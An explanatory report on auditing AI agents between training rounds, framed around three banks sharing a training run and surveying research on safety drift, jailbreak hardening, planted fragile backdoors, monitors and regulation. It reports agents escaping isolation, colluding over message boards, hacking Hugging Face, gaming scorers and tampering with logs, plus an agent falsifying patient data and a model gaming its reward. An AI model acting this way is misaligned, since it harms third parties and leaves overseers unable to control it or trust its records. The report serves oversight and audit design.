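Pan and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to each question. When they gave it a model's prediction instead, only 58% of the cases it reported were real, and it found 69% of the real cases. For the banks, this is a reason to give the judge the actual list of approvals and the correct account for each payment.

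To check the judge, people should label a random sample of trajectories from every version they compare, without knowing which version produced each one. The sample should include trajectories that the judge passed, because these may contain harms it missed. Those harms are hard to find by sampling. If people read 100 passed trajectories and find nothing wrong, as many as 3% of all passed trajectories could still be unsafe, which is higher than the overall rate in the example.

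An auditor can test the judge by mixing planted cases, like the edited trajectories in TraceSafe, with real ones and measuring how many of the planted cases it detects. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to detect than planted ones.

### Safety, refusals and unfamiliar attacks

After an alarm, a developer may train the system to resist the attacks that succeeded. An audit should then check more than whether those attacks still work. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* (ICML 2026) studies repeated rounds in which an attacking model searches for prompts that elicit harmful answers and a defending model is then trained to resist them. The rate of successful attacks fell to a safe level within three rounds.

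The defence did not carry over well to other kinds of attack. The study used PAIR, Crescendo and AutoDAN, three automated ways of creating jailbreaks. Models trained against only one of these still gave harmful answers to at least 10% of attacks from families left out of training.

Developers often mix harmless requests into safety training so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The study varied the share of these requests and measured direct safety, refusal of harmless requests, and robustness to other attack families. None of the mixtures passed all three measures. Two of the three possible two-measure audits approved checkpoints that were not robust. The study proposes reporting all three measures together, along with the attack families used in training.

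*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the tradeoff such a mixture creates. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult harmful prompts, then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks added. With their main method, adding the harmless prompts raised the rate of successful attacks from 2.1% to 5.1%. Across the methods they compared, it reduced refusals of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks from 74–84% to 30–51%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%.

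An auditor who looked only at attacks would prefer the version without harmless prompts, even though it refused about a third of ordinary requests. The banks might prefer the mixture if its higher rate of successful attacks stayed within their limit.

These studies used attacks designed to elicit harmful text. Comparable measures for the banks' agent would be the unsafe-action rate on direct requests, the completion rate on legitimate tasks, and the unsafe-action rate under attacks that the developer did not use in training. No one has tested whether these three would conflict in the same way.

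### Training to the test

Reusing the same scenarios every round gradually makes them less informative. Developers see which scenarios the system fails and fix those failures, perhaps by adding similar examples to the training data. The system then improves on the test without necessarily improving elsewhere.

*CHASE* (2026) measured this effect with attacks. Training a model on prompts produced by PAIR reduced PAIR's success score by 87%, but AutoDAN's by only 13%. Training another model against a learned attacker reduced PAIR's score by 28% and AutoDAN's by 51%. An auditor who used only PAIR would have chosen the first model, which was much weaker against AutoDAN.

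A fixed set of attacks can also go out of date. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attacking model and a guard model developed in response to each other. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, but new attacks still succeeded. An attacker with 150 strategies defeated the guard from the 50-strategy stage in 84% of attempts. If the banks tested each new version only with last year's attacks, its score could improve while it remained vulnerable to newer ones.

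The test can mislead even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the auditor passes any version with at most 8 unsafe scenarios in 400, and the true unsafe rate is 3%. One such version has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits ten equally unsafe versions and releases the first one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) makes a related mathematical point about systems that generate and check candidates one at a time. Releasing the first candidate to cross a threshold that is valid for a single check does not keep the overall error rate at the stated level.

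Held-out scenarios reduce these problems. The auditor keeps them secret from the developers and uses them only in full audits or to confirm a pass. If a version has an unsafe-action rate of 0.5% on the regression set and 4% on equally difficult held-out scenarios, the system has probably overfitted to the regression set. Some of the held-out scenarios should use different kinds of attack and different workflows, because new wordings of old cases would not reveal the weakness that CHASE found.

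Held-out scenarios also become less useful as developers learn about them. Once the auditor has described a failure in enough detail for the developer to fix it, the auditor should move that scenario to the regression set and add a new one to the held-out set. Developers can learn something even from pass or fail results if they can submit versions repeatedly, so the auditor should limit how often they may submit.

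The separation can easily fail. According to their description, Pan and colleagues searched for harmful changes on the test set and then trained the model to repair the cases they found. They report 72.6% fewer such cases afterwards, but if they counted these on the same prompts, part of the improvement may have come from training on the test set. In a separate test on 280 open-ended questions, the share of appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%.

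### Automated comparison of versions

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a software library that compares fine-tuned models with their original. It runs seven benchmarks and computes

drift = mean refusal rate of the original − mean refusal rate of the fine-tuned model

The mean covers only prompts that a model should refuse. SafeTune reports refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts separately, so a model can't improve its safety score by refusing those too. It also fixes random seeds, records the settings and turns off random sampling, which makes comparisons easier to repeat.

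A mean can hide a large decline on one benchmark. If refusals fall by 14 points on one benchmark and stay level on the other six, the mean falls by only 2 points. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that a higher mean does not certify a model as safe. Because SafeTune measures refusals in text, the banks could use it at most as a quick first check before an audit of tool calls.

An auditing agent can adapt its tests to what it finds, which a fixed benchmark can't do. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 tools for examining a fine-tuned model, the original model and the training data. After investigating, the agent gave a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with harmless fine-tuning, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits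 of harmful models it flagged when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful prompts adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
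| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Access to the training data mattered because it showed the agent what to look for. Some of the models gave harmful answers only to requests in a cipher, which the agent could learn from the training examples and then use itself. An auditor of the three banks cannot read their data, so the auditor's situation would be closer to those in the first two rows.

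These detection rates are uncertain because each row uses only 100 audits of harmless models. The 1% limit therefore allows a single false alarm, and one unusually high score can move the threshold. At that limit, adding data summaries to the tools in the fifth row, without the ability to run code, reduced detection from 47.7% to 4.2%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the same addition raised detection from 57.6% to 59.5%.

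Egler and colleagues had ten agents independently audit a model and another agent review their reports. With access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning, this method detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tuning without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

Some of the false alarms might be useful in an audit of successive versions. Egler and colleagues counted an alarm as false if the fine-tuning was meant to be harmless, but some of those models had become less safe. One trained on Kashmiri text, for instance, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. The banks would want to know about such a decline even if nobody intended it. The study doesn't show how reliably an auditing agent would find such a decline, and it tested for harmful answers, not harmful tool calls.

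### Decisions and records

An auditor who decides what to do only after seeing a bad result will be under pressure to explain it away. The banks could agree in advance on rules such as these. The numbers are illustrative and use the CUSUM evidence from the earlier example.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Evidence below 20 and no severe action | Continue |
| Evidence of 20 or more | Investigate by reading trajectories and testing new scenarios |
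| Evidence of 2,000 or more, or one confirmed severe action | Pause training and run a full audit |
| A full audit confirms that the version exceeds the limit | Return to the last version that passed |

A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 rounds between false alarms, so the auditor might investigate several of them in 100 rounds. This is acceptable because an investigation takes little effort, whereas a pause delays all three banks. Severe actions have a separate rule because a rate counts every forbidden action equally, and one attempt to empty a customer's account deserves attention even if the overall rate has not changed.

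Returning to an earlier version means restoring the whole system, including shared tool descriptions. Each bank also has to replace its local version. Training again on the same data could repeat the decline, so someone has to look for the cause before the next round.

The record of each test should contain the complete version of every agent, the versions of the judge and scenarios, the software settings, the random seeds and the full trajectories. A fixed seed helps an auditor reproduce a result, but in use, an agent that chooses its words partly at random may act differently on the next attempt. Some scenarios therefore need several runs with the settings the banks use.

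Memory is easy to overlook because the agent may rewrite it every day. If the banks saved only the weights from round 40, an auditor who tried to repeat that round's test a month later would be testing a different system.

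## Checks during training at AI companies and in law

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so an audit before release would not have covered it. OpenAI has since added checks during training and brought in outside evaluators, mostly voluntarily.

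### The July 2026 incident

The behaviour first appeared in training runs, two months before the break-in. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run receives a task it can't finish without the internet. It tries to get access and fails. |
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs start leaving requests for one another on a shared internal service. |
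| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet. An internal team observes the messages and the forbidden access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff link it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the service, and take it offline. |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume. Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
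| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed the break-in six days after it ended. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

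METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

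The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The evaluation measured whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. An auditor who judges an agent by its saved trajectories therefore needs assurance that the agent could not alter them.

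Training may have contributed to the misbehaviour. The prototype trained while the first message board and the internet access were available, and its agents built a new board after staff had closed the old one. But the agents in May had started leaving messages without any such history, so the sequence alone can't show what the agents learned from training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The August investigation could not do this because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June comes from OpenAI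 alone.

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so the incident is weak evidence of how often its products would behave this way. It does show that a test can cause harm. The auditor of the three banks would face a smaller version of this problem, because a simulated payment function does not prevent real payments if the test machine can also reach the real function.

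Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another unreleased OpenAI model that got onto the internet and published benchmark results it had been told to keep private. It adds that models in internal use increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors, so a fault in one version can affect the next before the public has access to either.

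### Monitoring training runs

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first responded to the incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and holding back its largest planned run. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training and test run with tools, to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the incident. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

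OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That may be soon enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but a bank's agent can complete a payment in seconds, so the bank would need a control that acts before the payment is sent.

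OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a run within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The model's software needs authorization from a central service before it produces output, and if that service fails, all requests are refused. Every agentic task also needs an approved safety justification.

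OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors, run on a replay of the July records, raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result, and that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the July tests.

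The system starts with small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and send suspicious cases to more thorough reviewers. OpenAI also sends these reviewers a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. This is the same precaution as having people read some of the trajectories that a judge has cleared.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

A monitor reacts to what a model is already doing. OpenAI also wants developers to justify a training run before it goes ahead, using a safety case, a method from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes making this argument earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured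 safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* set out the guidelines. These are the ones that matter most for testing successive versions:

- Several senior leaders review the safety case, and each of them can veto the run.
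- Developers measure whether a model recognises that it is under test, and set thresholds beyond which the run may not proceed.
- Security staff use checkpoints from the run itself to look for weaknesses in the environment that contains it.
- Transcripts go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- Developers can trace every later use of a misaligned model, for instance as a source of training data or as a grader.

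The last guideline deals with a problem that testing one version at a time can miss. Removing a flawed model does not remove its influence if it wrote training data for its successors. Dixit's experiment suggests that deleting the visibly harmful steps from that data would not be enough either.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects the guidelines to change. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers internal and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. It adds alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse for external deployment.

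A stage review examines a model when its use is about to change. If the three banks adopted only this rule, their agent would get one review before staff could use it and another before it dealt with customers. All 100 training rounds could fall between the two reviews, or training could continue after the second. The banks would also need a rule that makes a new training round a reason for review.

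### When a check is due

Companies had promised tests during training long before the incident. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and finds that they typically schedule evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled.

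That rule works for a model that a developer trains from the beginning, because the computation doubles many times. It would do almost nothing for the banks. Suppose they start from a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens and train an adapter on 10,000 trajectories of 2,000 tokens each, once per round. After 100 rounds they have processed

10,000 × 2,000 × 100 = 2 billion tokens,

which is about 0.013% of the original amount. Computation grows roughly in line with tokens, so the rule would not call for a single test.

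Other triggers depend on capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

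Capability triggers make sense for dangers that grow with ability, such as skill at attacking computers, but they are unreliable for safety drift. After Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on coding tasks, it almost stopped refusing harmful tasks. A capability trigger would have missed this because the model's success on harmless tasks did not change.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

All the checks so far depend on the company examining itself. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with agreements covering four organisations.

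| Evaluator | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, and whether tests and monitors would reveal it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | One run, with access to its checkpoints and trajectories |
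| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Access to checkpoints matters most for studying drift. With several checkpoints from one run, METR could determine when a behaviour appeared, which nobody could learn from the final model alone. Earlier work suggests this would be worthwhile. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint research with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses.

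METR examines the behaviour of particular versions, while Transluce examines whether OpenAI's tests are good. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking among the behaviours those tests should capture. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, an omission the blogger thezvi objects to in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such a check could examine, for example, who received the alert of 27 June and why the run continued.

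The organisations also have far less access than an employee does. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of them seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

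Rules on publication limit what outsiders will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the prototype behind the July incident was one.

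These pilots of a few months show that an outside evaluator can work with checkpoints from an unfinished training run, at least if the developer agrees. Their existence is not yet evidence about the safety of any version.

### Legal duties and voluntary practice

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent assessment of safety controls. Guidance from US federal agencies is also generally voluntary for private developers, unless a law or contract makes it binding. That guidance includes the practices that the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published in October 2026.

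The European Union comes closer to requiring tests during development. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by simulated attack. Companies may sign a Code of Practice, which describes how to do this, to help show that they comply. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points in a model's life, which they define by measures such as training computation, elapsed time or stage of development. They complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

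OpenAI has much discretion over when it assesses risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. This allows a test between two training rounds but does not require one. The rules for updating safety reports are more specific. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI also commits to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. A new payment tool could therefore require a revision even if the model's weights stayed the same. The wording applies less clearly to a model that becomes less safe without a change in capabilities.

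Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. If a developer produces a new version every month, an annual audit can coincide with at most one version in twelve. To cover the other eleven, an auditor would have to examine how the developer had tested them.

An audit of procedures and a test of a version can give opposite results. A company might test every version as promised, record an unsafe-action rate of 4% against a limit of 5%, and pass an audit of its procedures even though the banks would reject its agent. Another company might have a safe version but fail the audit because it has no record of who approved it. An annual audit can reasonably check whether the company tested each version, whether someone with authority read the results and whether anyone changed the limit afterwards, but it can't replace the tests.

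Courts may also decide some of these questions after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, and a judgment would come long after the versions concerned. OpenAI itself has asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national requirements based on capability, and for support of state laws until Congress acts.

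### Responsibility in a federation

OpenAI's checks rely on a single developer being able to see the training run, stop it and replace the result. The company can also say which of its legal entities is responsible for each duty. Blockport names OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU rules and OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's. The three banks, by contrast, are separate companies sharing one training run, and none can see the others' trajectories.

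The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models address part of this. If a consortium has such a model developed and puts it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium, depending on the case. For the banks, the provider would probably be the body that runs the server. The guidelines cover joint development in general and don't specify who must test the model between federated rounds.

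The banks might not count as providers at all. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies an existing general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. The banks' 0.013% is far below that. The extra duties for systemic risk would probably not apply to their starting model either, because the Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common estimate, pre-training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes

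6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations,

or about 7% of the threshold. The company that supplied the model would keep its duties for the version it released, and these provisions would give nobody a duty to test the version that comes out of round 40. Other law, on payments and data protection for example, would still apply to each bank.

The banks would therefore have to settle responsibility by contract. The server's operator could be responsible for testing each combined model, and each bank for the version it adapts and runs. The banks would also have to agree on who may stop a round. OpenAI's guidelines give several leaders a veto, but those leaders all work for the same company, while competing banks could abuse a veto or outvote one another. A simple compromise would let any bank refuse a new version for its own customers and keep using the last one that passed, provided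 the operator preserves the complete earlier system.

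## The case against testing only once, after training

If the three banks could agree on only one safety audit, they would probably hold it after the last training round, just before putting the agent to work. The argument against relying on that audit alone has five premises:

1. Safety changes from one version to the next, for better or worse.
2. Passing a test now does not guarantee safety after the next update.
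3. Agents can do harm before release.
4. A final test finds a fault late, when its cause is hard to trace and repair is costly.
5. The usual final test measures text and single agents.

The conclusion is that auditors should test successive versions. Some of the premises have much better evidence than others, and some would not support the conclusion even if they were true.

### Safety changes in both directions

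Ordinary training made agents less safe in most of the experiments described above, although Plaut found that agents kept most of an earlier safety gain. Comparisons of released models show both gains and losses in safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which now also covers newer models, contains 40 tasks in which breaking a rule helps an agent reach a target. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results and said it was correcting data errors.

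Li and colleagues compared older and newer models from nine product families. The share of runs with a deliberate violation fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. In three other families, the average severity score fell by more than chance would explain.

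Text tests show similar reversals. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for attacks on Google's open models and reports success rates of 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4, from only three searches per model. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 39.0% before reinforcement learning, 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions and 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks.

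The premise is therefore true, but product generations differ far more than two neighbouring rounds do, so the banks can't use these figures to predict how much will change in one round. Improvements also support the case for a single test, because later training may remove a fault before anyone outside the project encounters it.

### Two models with the same answers

The fine-tuning experiments show that a test result can become outdated. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, proves the stronger claim that no test of a model's outputs alone, however thorough, can guarantee that the model will stay safe after its next update.

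This definition of alignment uses a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question x and an answer y that the model must not give. A model f is aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair. It is robust if it stays aligned after one training step on a given set of examples, whatever the size of the step.

The proof constructs two models that give the same answers but store them differently. Part of a network can multiply its input by one table of weights and then by another, so that f(x) = W₂W₁x. Multiplying the first table by an invertible table A and the second by its inverse leaves every answer unchanged:

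W₂′W₁′x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

An auditor could ask both models any number of questions without finding a difference. But a training step changes each table by an amount that depends on the other table, and the tables now differ.

The effect appears even when each weight is a single number. Suppose one model has W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 1, while the other has W₁ = 10 and W₂ = 0.1. Both turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. Each then takes one small training step towards an output of 2, which increases each weight by 0.01 times the other weight. The first model's weights both become 1.01, and its output rises to 1.02. The second model's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, and its output rises to 2.00.

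In a large network, A contains many more numbers that can be chosen. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose them so that one training step on harmless data makes the model give a specific forbidden answer to an unrelated question. The number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden units.

To test the idea on language models, they trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with two goals at once:

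training loss = error on safe answers now + error on unsafe answers after one simulated harmless step

The simulated step used 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The single real step that followed used either the same examples or different ones. The table gives the percentage of safe replies on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training.

| Data for the one step | Llama, original | Llama, fragile | Mistral, original | Mistral, fragile |
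|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step yet | 97.5 | 95.4 | 85.2 | 94.8 |
| The same Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 8.5 | 80.9 | 4.4 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 9.4 | 85.1 | 23.2 |
| Dolly (other instructions) | 98.7 | 22.3 | 78.8 | 8.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.5 | 92.3 | 78.6 | 85.3 |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original, so an auditor choosing between them on this test would have picked the wrong one. The effect was weak when the update used mathematics problems, and it did not appear when Bakman and colleagues prepared and updated the models with a step one-tenth as large.

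Bakman and colleagues induced this fragility deliberately and do not know whether it arises naturally. They think milder forms might, such as a decline after several harmless updates. The fragile and sound models they trained are also not exactly equal, as those in their proof are, so a thorough enough test might tell them apart. They reply that a developer could train the fragile model to pass any fixed benchmark. This reply applies to published tests, but not to an audit that keeps some scenarios secret.

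The proof also limits repeated output tests, because a test after round 40 can't guarantee the safety of the version from round 41. The auditor can test the new version before anyone uses it, when the change may be visible in its outputs. An auditor with access to the weights could also apply a trial update to a copy and test that, but the mathematics result suggests that the trial data would have to resemble the real data.

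Looking inside the model might also help, because the two models in the proof differ internally. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) derives a safety score from a model's internal activity. Across 14 models, the score correlated at only −0.55 with how often they complied with harmful requests. The check has also not yet been tested on a model built to be fragile.

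These objections apply when people rely on an old test result after the system has changed. If training really stops after the final test, there is no later update to make the result out of date.

### Harm before release

An unreleased prototype carried out most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so agents can do harm before release. How far this applies to the banks depends on what their agent can do between training rounds. Each bank receives every combined model, and a bank that lets the agent from round 40 answer customers has released it, whatever the project calls that version.

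If the banks keep intermediate versions away from customers, the risk comes from training itself. An agent may practise on simulated payments, but if it collects its training examples by doing real work, it could do harm in any round.

An audit between rounds can stop an unsafe saved version from being put to work, but stopping an agent that starts misbehaving during a round, before there is a new version to test, requires containment and monitoring. This premise therefore supports earlier checks in general, but it supports audits only for versions that will act.

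### Finding a fault late

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, traced two faults while training its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an undated post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that one arose because the training process originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

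Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. While monitoring training, the company saw the share of replies with edits falling and changed the reward. These are the company's own examples, and neither fault was dangerous. They show that a developer can trace a fault during training, but not that tracing it afterwards would have been harder.

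If the banks have saved every version, an auditor can trace a fault found in the final audit to the round in which it appeared. Suppose the original model passed and the agent from round 100 fails. The auditor tests round 50, then round 25 or 75, and continues halving the interval. Seven tests are enough to find the round. With 4,000 scenarios per test, that is 28,000 runs, which are needed only if the final version fails.

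This search works if the fault persists once it has appeared. It doesn't work well for alignment erosion, where no single round is to blame, and it identifies the round but not the bank whose data caused the problem. The saved versions would also have to be complete, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends linking each installed change to later behaviour. Still, missing records account for much of the difficulty of tracing a fault, and the banks could prevent those gaps without repeated audits.

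There is little evidence that repairing a model after training is difficult. Latif and colleagues repaired a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with only 30 different training prompts. In each step, their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. It also pulls the weights back towards their starting values to protect the model's other skills. The repaired model gave fewer unsafe responses and kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. However, the same judge model scored responses in both training and evaluation, and the study tested only text.

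A more serious concern is that a late repair may not change how a model acts, since the chat-based repair by MacDiarmid and colleagues did not. An early check would be especially valuable if reward hacking regularly led to broader misalignment, but the evidence on that is mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute partly reproduced this effect in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat without becoming more broadly misaligned.

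### What the test contains

According to *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), most benchmarks score only final outputs or end states, though many violations occur partway through a task. In the GAP results, models sometimes refused in text after attempting the forbidden call, which a test that scored only the final text would miss.

Li and colleagues' experiment adds another reason to test actions. When they asked each model to judge its own trajectories afterwards, Grok 4.20 recognised 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and GPT-5.5 recognised 14 of 17. Asking these models about ethics would therefore have revealed little about what they did under pressure. Behaviour also varied with the role. In two tasks with nearly the same data and tools, models falsified results in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article but only 4.5% when preparing a grant application. The benchmark covers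 only single agents.

These faults are in the content of the test, so running it at a different time would not correct them. The banks would learn little about payments from a text-only test, even if they ran it after each of 100 rounds. They could fully answer the criticism with one final audit of the whole team that included tool calls and realistic roles. The fifth premise is therefore a reason to improve the audit, but not by itself a reason to repeat it.

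### Two runs with the same ending

A thought experiment shows what a final audit can and can't miss. Suppose the banks train their agent twice, for 100 rounds each time. In one run, the agent attempts forbidden actions in about 1% of scenarios throughout. In the other, the rate rises to 8% between rounds 40 and 60 and then falls back. Both runs end with the same weights, prompts, memory and tools.

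Because the final agents have the same weights, they will behave alike under the same conditions. They will also respond alike to the next update, unlike the two models in the hair-trigger proof, which gave the same answers but had different weights. An auditor who wants to know how the released agent will behave can therefore, in principle, ignore its training history.

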